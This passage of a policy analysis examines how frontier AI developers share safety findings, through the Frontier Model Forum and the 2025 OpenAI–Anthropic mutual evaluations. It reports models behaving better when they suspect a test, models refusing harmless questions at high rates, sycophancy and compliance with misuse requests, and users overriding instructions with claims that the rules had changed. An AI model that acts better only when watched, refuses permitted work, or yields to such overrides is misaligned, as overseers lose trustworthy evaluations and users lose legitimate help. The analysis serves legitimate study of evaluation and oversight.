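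Both systems also had a regulator behind them. The FAA can reward a pilot for reporting by waiving a licence suspension, but a government without the power to impose penalties couldn't offer that reward. The oil spill commission insisted that self-policing should only supplement regulation. It cited American power companies that managed their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan after the industry had fought off regulation. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

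*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends copying parts of both systems. It proposes an anonymous, voluntary database of AI incidents modelled on ASRS, with mandatory disclosure for severe incidents. It also suggests that frontier developers might jointly own an insurer to cover catastrophes. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in promoting insurance, but the nuclear case supports the idea up to a point. A joint insurer could insist on inspections, though it would have real power over developers only if they couldn't easily do business without its cover.

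AI developers can also keep incidents quiet more easily than airlines or nuclear plants can. Outsiders notice when a plane crashes or a reactor shuts down, and air traffic controllers often witness even near misses. An AI agent's misbehaviour may leave traces only in the developer's own logs. A promise of leniency would then attract fewer reports, because developers have little need for leniency if they expect nobody to find out. Inspections like INPO's would work better, but few developers would let a rival's engineers read their logs. They might accept independent inspectors, as OpenAI has agreed to do with its four outside evaluators.

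Removing names also works less well in a small group. A nuclear engineer who reads an anonymous lesson knows only that it came from one of 65 other sites. If the Forum's six members pooled incidents, each would know that an anonymous report came from one of five companies, and a detail about the model or the product would often reveal which. Anonymity is easier to protect in a scheme for a wider range of companies, such as the one MITRE runs for AI incidents. Its trusted contributors exchange anonymised reports, and more than 15 companies helped to shape it, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Announces AI Incident Sharing Project*. MITRE says it takes the same approach with ASIAS.

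An intermediary for frontier developers could wait until it had reports of several similar incidents and describe them together. This would hide the source better, but it would lose detail that engineers need and delay the warning. If other developers needed to act within days, the company that had the incident would probably have to accept that the others would guess its identity.

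## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Frontier developers already have an intermediary for sharing some of their safety findings. The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, after working for a year with its members' technical experts and lawyers. All six members have signed it. The Forum describes the sharing as voluntary, so a member that finds a dangerous flaw presumably has no duty to tell the others.

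The Forum first practised sharing with material that its members had already published, such as OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models, and made sure that the right researchers at the other firms heard about it. This was a sensible place to start because members gave up no exclusivity by sharing what was already public.

### What members may share and how they may use it

The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from). Information about threats covers who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, how they do it and what technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale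 harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. The Frontier Model Forum's page on the scheme, *FMF Information Sharing*, still listed the same categories in June 2026.

The Forum kept the list short to bring together the people at each company who build the defences, and to spare them information they couldn't act on.

A member may use the information it receives only for the nine purposes below, which the Frontier Model Forum set out in May 2026. The last column gives a rough judgement, which isn't part of the agreement, of whether each use could also make the receiver's product more attractive.

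| Permitted use | What the receiver may do | Could it also help the product? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat detection and security | Spot attackers and build profiles of them | Hardly |
| Safe development of models | Create artificial training examples that close known safety gaps | Yes, because the training changes the model that customers use |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for particular threats | Hardly |
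| Model evaluations | Build safety tests and stage practice attacks | A little, because tests also reveal ordinary faults |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks | Yes, if the model also refuses fewer harmless requests |
| Safety research | Advance research and support independent evaluations | Yes, because a model that is easier to control is often more useful |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures | Hardly |
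| Monitoring and detection | Notice odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse | A little, because this can also stop copying |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair holes in its own systems | Hardly |

The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that let members exchange this information in confidence, protect their intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It hasn't explained how these systems work. Outsiders can't tell whether a member must inform all five others or can choose among them, whether the Forum removes the sharing member's name, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. The agreement might contain a residuals clause, which would let staff use whatever they remembered and so weaken all nine limits.

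### How a limit on use makes giving cheaper

Many safety findings also have a commercial use, which usually accounts for most of the value of keeping them exclusive. Suppose two members each have such a finding. When one shares its finding for safety use, the receiver gains 8 and the giver loses 1. Commercial use gives the receiver only 3 more, because competition passes most of the benefit on to customers, while the giver loses another 12 in competitive advantage. If the members swap findings without restrictions, each gains 11 and loses 13, ending up 2 worse off. If they may use the findings only for safety, each gains 8 and loses 1, ending up 7 better off.

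An honest member can benefit from sharing even if partners sometimes break the limit. If a partner breaks it with probability k, the member expects to lose 1 + 12k and gain 8, so it still comes out ahead as long as k is below about 58%. This may be why companies that distrust each other can accept terms they have little means of enforcing. But if a finding could transform a product, and its commercial use would lose the giver 200 instead of 12, sharing would benefit the giver only if the chance of a breach were below 3.5%.

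A company can also improve its product while keeping to the limit. A biology student and a would-be poisoner might both ask how a certain bacterium resists antibiotics. The Forum used shared information to build datasets of such prompts, which can help a developer train its model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Customers dislike needless refusals, so a company could use the data as intended and win business from the member that supplied it, probably without breaching the agreement.

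Deliberate misuse is also hard to prove. A developer that suspected a rival could plant an invented phrase in a collection of jailbreaks before sharing it, then check whether the rival's model completes the phrase. If it did, the developer would know that the rival had trained on the collection. But the agreement allows training that closes safety gaps, so the developer still wouldn't know whether the rival had also used the collection for other purposes. Restricting shared material to safety staff would help, though they work with product teams and sometimes join them.

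### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, but none of its examples was a finding about a dangerous capability. The Forum may have left such findings out to be discreet, or members may find them harder to share. In May the Forum called the first year's results promising and said that sharing had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across the member firms, but it didn't describe any of the improvements.

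It is quite possible that the exchange works well. The only evidence, though, comes from the organisation that runs it, and four things that would help an outsider judge are missing:

- The text of the agreement, which would show what members must do and what happens if they don't.
- The number of items they have shared, preferably by category. Six members could truthfully report success after sharing five jailbreaks or 5,000.
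- The balance between members. If two companies supply nearly everything, they may lose patience with the rest.
- A check by someone independent of the Forum and its members.

The Forum could publish most of this without revealing any jailbreaks. American airlines are at least as protective of their flight data, yet government auditors were able to report how many airlines supplied each kind.

Researchers can learn little without such disclosures. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on a set of pledges, including one to share safety information with other companies and governments. The six Forum members had the six highest overall scores, at least 60% each, while the average for all 16 was 53%. However, the scores were based only on what companies had published by the end of 2024, before the agreement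 existed. A company that shared a great deal privately without saying so in public would have got no credit for it. Wang and colleagues recommend measures such as a public report, six months after a company makes a commitment, on what it has done about each part. The Forum's members could easily publish such a report on their agreement.

People in the field don't seem to think the agreement has solved the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from several of its recommendations, though less obviously from better information sharing.

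### Copying by outsiders

Members have a simpler reason to cooperate when they all face the same outside party. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some let customers distill them for products that don't compete with theirs. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a rival model this way without permission.

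On 7 April 2026, Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect such copying. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* adds that they were sharing it through the Forum. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic had already accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying from its Claude model.

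A developer probably loses by keeping a warning about copying to itself. If Anthropic discovers a network of fake accounts and tells nobody, the network's operators can keep copying from OpenAI and Google. The resulting model will compete with Anthropic's too, so Anthropic gains if its rivals block the same accounts. A cheap imitation of any leading model can take customers from all the leading developers, so a member can't count on the copying hurting its rivals more than itself.

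Sharing also makes detection more accurate. Suppose a company has a million accounts, 200 of which belong to copiers, and its test catches 90% of copiers but wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. The test will flag 180 copiers and about 1,000 honest customers, so most of the flagged customers are innocent. Now suppose all these customers also use a second company, which runs an equally good test. About 162 copiers will fail both tests, but only about one honest customer will. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because an honest customer with unusual habits, such as a firm that tests models, might well fail both. The companies would also have to compare details of their customers, which rivals normally keep from each other.

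Nobody has shown publicly how much damage the copying does. Hindustan Times notes that the three companies haven't produced evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on it. The only figure, billions of dollars a year in lost profit, comes from US officials through one unnamed person. The lack of evidence matters a good deal for government policy towards China, but less for the exchange, because members will cooperate as long as they believe the threat is serious.

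The 2025 agreement may not cover distillation. A copier's accounts could count as a threat, because the agreement includes unauthorised access to models. But members may use shared information only for safety and security, and they also want to stop copying because it costs them sales. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, anyone can misuse it. This safety argument is reasonable despite the members' commercial motive, but that motive makes it harder to separate safety from business. So far, the companies have limited what they exchange because they are unsure how antitrust law applies.

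### Dangerous capabilities

Members have much more to lose from telling each other what their own models can do. If a developer discovered, two months before launch, that its new model could find serious flaws in banking software within hours, it could warn the other members so that they could test their own models for the same ability and prepare safeguards. But they would also learn that the developer had a lead, that the ability was within reach and perhaps that a launch was near. A rival could benefit without misusing the report, because its managers would know that investing in the same direction was likely to succeed and a contract couldn't make them forget it.

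A use restriction therefore protects the details of a finding much better than the fact that the finding exists. A method for testing whether a model can attack a bank is fairly safe to share, because the recipient needs it for safety work and it reveals little about the sharer's model. The sharer's results from running that test on its own model are more sensitive.

This sensitivity falls sharply at launch, when customers and outside testers start finding out what the model can do. If developers keep quiet until then, as the aerospace engineers did before a contract award, other members will hear about a new capability at about the same time as the public and have little time to prepare. A developer might be more willing to warn a government tester early, because the tester doesn't sell models. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers already have voluntary channels to the US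 government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government would then have to decide whether to alert the other developers and how much to tell them.

### Why members may hold back

Economists studied groups like this long before AI developers formed one. From the late 1990s, the US government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, whose members warn each other about cyberattacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) examined whether companies in such a group would actually share information.

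In their model, two firms each spend money on security, and the spending lowers the chance of a breach. Each firm also passes on a fraction of what it learns. In the simplest version, what a partner passes on is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Let x* be what a firm would spend alone and θ the fraction that each firm shares. Each firm then spends x* minus θ times its partner's spending. For two identical firms, this works out as

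x = x*/(1 + θ).

If two developers would each spend $10 million working alone but instead share half of what they learn, each needs to spend only about $6.7 million. The other's findings are worth another $3.3 million to it, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost. The table shows what happens if one of them withholds its findings.

| What happens | This firm spends | Its partner spends |
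| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |
| Both share half | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
| Only the partner shares | $5 million | $10 million |
| Only this firm shares | $10 million | $5 million |

A firm never saves money by sharing, whatever its partner does, and if the partner shares, the firm saves $1.7 million by withholding. A partner that receives nothing has to do more research of its own, and half of that research goes to the firm that withheld. Gordon and colleagues prove that if each firm may choose how much to share, and nothing else rewards sharing, both share nothing.

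The firms in this model don't compete. Gordon and colleagues assumed that a breach at one firm brings the other no extra profit, because they wanted to isolate the less obvious obstacles to sharing. Each firm still holds back information because sharing more would lead its partner to make less effort of its own, whereas a firm in von Hippel's model holds back to protect its lead.

The temptation to hold back changes as a group grows. If six firms in the same example all shared half, each would spend about $2.9 million. A firm that held back would spend about $1.7 million, saving 42%, compared with 25% in a group of two, although the saving in dollars is smaller. The example makes large groups look better than they would be in one way, because it assumes that no two firms discover the same thing.

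Sharing can even leave a firm less secure. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, a firm that receives information cuts its own security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. But the calculation leaves out harm to people outside the group, and a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon would harm mainly outsiders. So if the Forum's members respond to sharing by cutting their own testing, they could benefit while making everyone else less safe.

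As one possible remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for its partners' actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. A member that withheld a warning would then pay for the damage. But someone would have to verify the losses, and a jailbreak may cause the model's developer no measurable loss.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Better security makes customers more willing to buy, and some of the benefit spills over to the other firm. Stronger demand also relieves the pressure on both firms to cut prices. As a result, when one firm shares or invests more, the other wants to do so too. Sharing is more valuable when the products are close substitutes, and it benefits large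 firms more than small ones.

This seems to contradict the steel survey, in which managers were less willing to help direct competitors, but the two kinds of information have different effects. A better way to roll steel lets one mill take customers from another, while in Gal-Or and Ghose's model a report of a security problem can make customers trust both sellers more. Information about jailbreaks could have either effect. A bank that is nervous about AI may not buy any model until the whole industry looks safer, while a bank that has already decided to buy may choose the model with the best security record.

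Gal-Or and Ghose also include leakage costs, the harm a firm suffers when its disclosures get out. In January 2003, for example, Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a US government-sponsored reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed the company's findings to third parties, some of which might have been competitors. In the model, a firm's leakage costs rise as it shares more and fall as the other firm shares more, perhaps because a company looks less bad when its rival has admitted to similar problems. A Forum member that shares a lot while the others share little would therefore have the highest leakage costs.

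Together, the two models suggest that large, closely competing developers have good reason to join the Forum but may contribute less than they could. Long relationships might overcome this, as they did in steel, as long as members notice who is holding back. Noticing is harder in the Forum because members volunteer findings instead of answering questions.

### How much members could learn from each other

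The value of the exchange also depends on how much the members' findings overlap. If two companies have found the same jailbreaks, neither learns anything by swapping them. Comparing their lists would reveal the overlap, which could then be used to roughly estimate how many jailbreaks neither has found. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, with a method called capture-recapture.

Suppose company A has found 60 jailbreaks that work on most models, company B has found 50, and 15 appear on both lists. A has therefore found 30% of B's jailbreaks. If A has also found about 30% of all jailbreaks, there are around 200 in total. Sharing would give A 35 new ones and B 45, but together they would know of only 95, so more than half would still be undiscovered. If the overlap were 45, A would learn of only five new jailbreaks, but the two companies would already know nearly all of the estimated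 67.

The method assumes that A and B search independently. If both look in the obvious places first, their lists will overlap more and the true total will be higher than the estimate. Even so, the Forum could publish how much members' lists overlap without revealing any jailbreak, and that figure would be better evidence of the value of sharing than a claim that results are promising.

When members' findings overlap little, exchanging them is more useful, but members are also more reluctant to share. Rivals are unlikely to make the same discoveries soon, so keeping each finding exclusive remains valuable for longer.

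Accuracy matters as much as quantity. A false report wastes the time of five security teams, and members can't check a warning about an attacker as easily as they can test a jailbreak. Meserole told Congress that sharing channels should favour information people can act on over volume. This is good advice, but a member that contributes little could use it as an excuse.

A count of jailbreaks treats trivial and serious ones alike. In November 2026 the Forum published a draft scale for rating their severity, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria, which closely resemble those in the draft that Anthropic had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The most important criterion is the ability an attacker gains. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic would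 score zero on this criterion if the attacker could buy the same service on the black market.

The scale could help members track what each of them contributes, but it covers only cyberattacks. The Forum was taking comments on it until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then. The baseline also changes as models and other tools improve. A jailbreak that scores three one year may score zero two years later, so members would have to record each item's score at the time they shared it.

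### Should safety findings be public?

One objection to the whole arrangement is that companies should publish what they learn about safety. The public bears much of the risk, developers outside the Forum need the same warnings, and independent researchers might find mistakes that six companies have missed. Arrow's case for making information free to everyone supports this objection. Sharing information privately also lets members decide which problems the public hears about.

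Outside researchers have some reason to be suspicious of confidential exchanges. AI Frontiers describes how developers respond to FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. They listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't promise to act. Even a well-connected organisation has little influence if it can't publish, because the threat of publication gives developers a reason to hurry. Members of a confidential exchange give up that threat.

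The usual reply is that some details are too hazardous to publish. Attackers can use a working jailbreak for biological weapons as soon as it appears, while developers may need days or weeks to block it. The Frontier Model Forum says that some of the tools it wants to distribute are too sensitive to release publicly for this reason. The argument is clearly right for working prompts but much weaker for general lessons, because an attacker gains little from reading that long conversations tend to wear down a model's safeguards.

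The commercial argument is less noble but has some merit. A company's lawyers may let its researchers tell five rivals about a flaw under a contract, but not journalists, customers or people who might sue. Sharing the flaw privately is better than keeping it secret but worse than publishing it. Outsiders usually can't tell which the company would otherwise have done, so members should have to explain why they are keeping a finding private.

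The most sensible rule is probably to share privately first and publish later, leaving out anything an attacker could use directly. A member could send the others the working prompt at once, then publish a description of the weakness and the repair after a fixed period, say 60 days. Anthropic already does something similar for flaws in other people's software. The Forum has made a general promise to publish more about its work on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, which it could postpone more easily than a deadline.

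### Developers outside the Forum

Several important developers don't belong to the Forum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that have published policies for managing severe risks from their models. Only half of them, the Forum's members, take part in the exchange. The others are Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia. The list doesn't include DeepSeek or Moonshot.

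In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it planned to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and also looking at what members might share with governments. It doesn't appear to have announced any outside participant by the end of the year. The most recent new members in the Forum's news list, as of September 2026, were Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. Other groups have formed with different members. SpaceX and Nvidia have joined four of the Forum's members in a White House accord on AI safety, whose signatories met officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body.

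Existing members have reasons to admit newcomers slowly. Each new member is another possible source of leaks. If every member had a 2% chance of leaking something serious in a given year, the chance of at least one such leak would be 11% with six members and 21.5% with 12. A newcomer with a small research team may also receive more information than it shares, and there is no public record of contributions to show members what they could fairly expect from it.

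Yet there is a strong case for including more developers when a flaw affects everyone's models. Criminals will use whichever model still has the flaw, so fixes at five companies don't help much if a sixth never heard about it. The Forum could admit outsiders to part of the exchange, giving them warnings and fixes but not information about members' capabilities.

Chinese developers are the hardest to share information with. Some of their models are similar enough to American ones to have the same weaknesses, and anyone can download most of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic accuse several of these companies of copying, and members could hardly discuss how to catch copiers with the companies they suspect. Sending technical details to a foreign company might also break export control law, and Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on this. For now, American developers can probably warn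 their Chinese competitors only by publishing.

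## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange findings in private, so outsiders can't check them. But in the summer of 2025 two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and on 27 August both published their findings. Because the companies gave each other access to their models instead of their own test results, neither had to trust the other's description of its models.

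### What each company could see

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes the tests Anthropic ran on OpenAI's models in June and early July. OpenAI (2025) describes its own tests of Anthropic's models. Both companies looked mainly for signs of misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users want.

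| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | Public API, with some safety filters relaxed | The same |
| Main subjects | Flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, evading oversight | Obeying the right instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |
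| Main method | Long conversations run by a Claude-based agent | Fixed sets of prompts, and 13 scenarios for agents |

An API lets a customer's own software send text to a model. Anyone could buy this access, so the agreement mainly added permission and weaker filters. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models because they would have blocked the tests before the model could respond. The results therefore describe the models alone, and ChatGPT or the Claude app might have behaved better.

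The access was slightly unequal. OpenAI's report quotes the reasoning Claude Opus 4 wrote before answering, whereas Anthropic couldn't run tests that depend on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. It isn't clear whether either could ask the other for changes. Both reports include excerpts from the conversations instead of full transcripts, and neither states the terms of the agreement.

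### What they found

Anthropic found no model from either company egregiously misaligned. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially on misuse. They usually complied when simulated users simply asked for bomb recipes, spyware or plans for attacks on sporting events. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In the worst cases, the models came to encourage simulated users who seemed delusional.

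OpenAI found Claude slightly better than o3 at following a business's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. Claude was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI also ran each model through 13 scenarios designed to elicit cheating or lying, 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

The models differed most clearly on factual questions they had to answer from memory. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of them. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music questions and Opus 4 refused 62%. Of the ones they answered, Sonnet got only 25% right and Opus 50%. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often. On questions about real people it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones. On a second set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers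 to wrong ones.

So which company's model is more truthful depends on the measure. The table uses invented figures for two models that each get half their answers right.

| Result on 100 questions | Cautious model (refuses 70) | Bold model (refuses 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 48 |
| Right answers | 15 | 48 |
| Share of answers that are right | 50% | 50% |

The first company could truthfully advertise its few wrong answers, and the second its many right ones. The difference may also matter little in practice, since OpenAI says all the models do extremely well on such questions when they can look things up.

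Anthropic's tests produced almost the opposite result on refusals. In its extreme scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, more than any other model, while Sonnet 4 did so in less than 1%. These refusals mostly concerned harmless work in areas that sound dangerous, such as cybersecurity. Each company found that a rival's model refused too much, and both were probably right, but the refusal rates mean very little without knowing what the testers asked.

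### What each side gained and risked

OpenAI and Anthropic each lost little exclusivity value, because the models were already on sale and a rival could have discovered much of what the tests revealed by paying for access. In return, each company had another laboratory's experts try to make its models misbehave, using scenarios that its own staff hadn't thought of. Bowman and colleagues point out that these tests can vary in so many ways that no single team can try every variation.

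Each company also learned about faults in its own tests. OpenAI uses another model to grade answers, and its staff found that this grader often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. It made this mistake with every model, but more often with Claude. A company that tests only its own models may never notice that its grader judges their style of refusal more accurately than other styles.

Bad publicity was the most obvious risk. The news that GPT-4.1 will help plan an attack looks worse coming from a competitor than from OpenAI. By the time the results were published, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, so both could say that they had already made improvements. The delay made publication less risky for the companies. It also made the results less useful to their customers, who had been using the older models all summer, although VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic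 cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* presented the exercise as something that could help businesses choose between models.

The companies also learned how their rival's models fail. OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor who must not reveal the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. Sonnet 4 tended to give in when the user claimed that the rules had changed, and o3 when the user appealed to authority or kindness. A competitor could use such details in a sales pitch or to find further weaknesses. But OpenAI published them, which gave up any private advantage and also made them available to attackers.

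### The dispute over access

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* summarises a Wired report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and responses to dangerous requests. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code, its programming tool, in the run-up to GPT-5. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI said it had used the access for standard benchmarking and safety work, and that it hadn't restricted Anthropic's access in return.

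Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* described the collaboration as intriguing in light of this quarrel. The two are compatible because the value of keeping Claude from a rival depends on what the rival would do with it. Anthropic loses little if OpenAI checks whether Claude gives bomb recipes, but it could lose a great deal if OpenAI uses Claude to build a better programming model, since Anthropic led in programming. In June, when the joint tests began, Anthropic also withdrew most of the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

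Both companies restrict the use of their services to develop competing models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model unless Anthropic expressly approves. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's business agreement has a narrower rule that forbids customers to use a model's output to develop competing models, with certain exceptions. OpenAI's consumer terms contain a similar ban.

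Testing a rival's model is also part of developing one's own. If OpenAI's staff find that Claude follows standing instructions better than o3 and then train the next model to match it, they have both done safety research and improved a competing product. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but The Decoder reported that it didn't make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. A written exception could have prevented some of the argument by specifying which staff could use the access, which tests they could run and how they could use the answers.

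Anthropic's terms protect a rival's tests fairly well. The customer keeps the rights to its prompts and owns the answers, both count as the customer's confidential information, and Anthropic may not train on them. The terms give Anthropic much less protection if a rival misuses its model. They exclude lost profits and limit most damages to the fees that the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which might be far less than the sales Anthropic lost. A court order is possible but slow. Suspending access is quicker, and it is the same penalty that steel engineers imposed on people who didn't return favours.

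### Why rivals misreport

If OpenAI and Anthropic had each tested their own models and exchanged the scores, each would have had to trust the other to report truthfully. The economist Amir Ziv studied this problem in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem* (1993). Earlier theories had mostly assumed that firms that agree to share information will share it truthfully. Ziv dropped that assumption and found that competing firms have reason to misreport their costs when nobody can check.

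An example, with numbers that aren't Ziv's, shows why. Two firms sell the same product, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit they make between them. Each unit costs either firm $40 to make. If both know this, each makes 20 units, the price is $60 and each earns $400. Now firm A lies and convinces firm B that its cost is only $10 per unit. B expects A to make many more units, so it cuts its own production to 10. A makes 25, and the price is $65. A earns $625, which is $225 more than before, while B earns $250.

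B can work this out too, so it should ignore A's claim to have low costs, since A would say so whatever its costs were. This hurts A if it is honest. If its costs really are $10, it earns $1,600 when B believes it and $1,225 when B thinks its costs are $40, a difference of $375. A can solve the problem if claiming low costs is expensive. If making the claim costs between $225 and $375, an honest firm would still spend part of its gain to make it, and a dishonest one wouldn't.

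Opening a model to a rival's testers works in much the same way. The developer risks little if the model behaves as claimed, but if it has exaggerated, it will soon face an embarrassing report. An AI developer's lies may differ in direction from those in the example. It might overstate its model's safety to impress customers, or play down a new ability so that rivals don't hurry to match it. In both cases, a rival has good reason to discount a score it can't check.

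Giving each other access mostly solves this problem between the two companies, but readers still have to trust each tester's account of the other's model. Mutual testing could make both sides lenient, since each knows the other is writing a report too. There is little sign of that here, given how bluntly Anthropic described GPT-4.1. Each company also published results that favoured its rival, which it had no commercial reason to invent.

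### Why honest results are hard to compare

A developer can mislead without lying by choosing which results to report. If chance moves each test result up or down by about 5 points (one standard deviation), a company that runs 20 tests and publishes the best five will make its model look about 6 points safer than it is. Mutual testing takes this choice away from the developer because the rival picks the tests, but the rival could pick tests on which its own models do well.

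The set-up matters as much as the choice of tests. Anthropic ran most of its tests through software built for Claude, in which a model writes commands to other programs as ordinary text. OpenAI's models use a different format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with these commands in about 6% of conversations, and Anthropic attributed most of them to its own software. The mistakes made its most complex tests, such as those on deception and self-preservation, harder to interpret. Anthropic published no numbers on those two subjects, but for a different reason. The agent that ran the tests often had trouble carrying out the scenarios as intended, and the model that scored them often had trouble following the consequences.

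Identical conditions don't always make a comparison fair. OpenAI's models can normally receive instructions in a developer message as well as the system message. In OpenAI's tutoring test, o3 scored above 98% and GPT-4.1 above 75% with a developer message. Claude has no such feature, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison. This made the conditions more equal, but it tested OpenAI's models in a setup that a careful business customer might not use.

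Anthropic's ranking of the models on misuse changed when it used a different method. In its main tests, o3 was at least as good as the Claude models at refusing to help with misuse. Anthropic then used a second automated tester, which received no list of scenarios and made many short attempts to find bad behaviour, 50 times for each model. On that test, o3 was no better than the Claude 4 models. A reader who saw only one of these results would have misjudged how firm it was.

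Where a test's prompts come from can also bias its results. OpenAI's staff found many of their prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then used the same prompts on Claude. Suppose two models have 100 weak points each and share 30 of them. A test built from the first model's weak points will find all 100 in that model but only 30 in the second, although the two are equally weak. OpenAI said that Claude's good score on conflicting instructions was partly to be expected for this reason. The bias can instead favor the developer's own model if the developer has since trained it on the prompts.

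Grading is another possible source of error. OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations each. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap. In one example, a user wanted a polite pretext for rejecting tenants with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused and explained the law, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to choose tenants without first refusing, and the grader failed it. Anthropic used Claude to score its conversations, usually without telling it which model it was judging. This helps prevent favouritism, though Claude may still favour answers that resemble its own.

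Some models also notice that they are in a test. In one of OpenAI's scenarios a supervisor offered Opus 4 extra powers if it promised not to use a certain tool, and its reasoning included the thought that this might be a test. OpenAI's o3 decided that an impossible programming task was probably a trap. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. If it recognises a share d of the tests and always behaves well in those, then

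measured rate of bad behaviour = (1 − d) × true rate.

If two models both misbehave 10% of the time but behave well whenever they recognise a test, they would score 8% and 3% if the first recognised 20% of the tests and the second 70%. The second model would look much safer, and readers couldn't tell why from the scores. Tests may also overstate misbehaviour, because an obviously artificial story can draw out behaviour that would hardly ever occur in real use. Bowman and colleagues say they remain unsure about this.

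Both companies acknowledged most of these limits. OpenAI warned against sweeping claims, and Anthropic said that its absolute scores were meaningless because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. The results are good evidence that certain behaviour exists, but they do not support a reliable ranking of the two companies.

### Making results easier to check

| Remedy | What it improves | What remains |
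| --- | --- | --- |
| Access for the rival | The rival can produce its own evidence | Its tests may suit its own models |
| Shared protocols | Everyone uses the same tests and scoring | Developers may train their models to pass |
| Repetition by an outside evaluator | Someone who sells no models checks the result | The evaluator needs access as good as the rival's |
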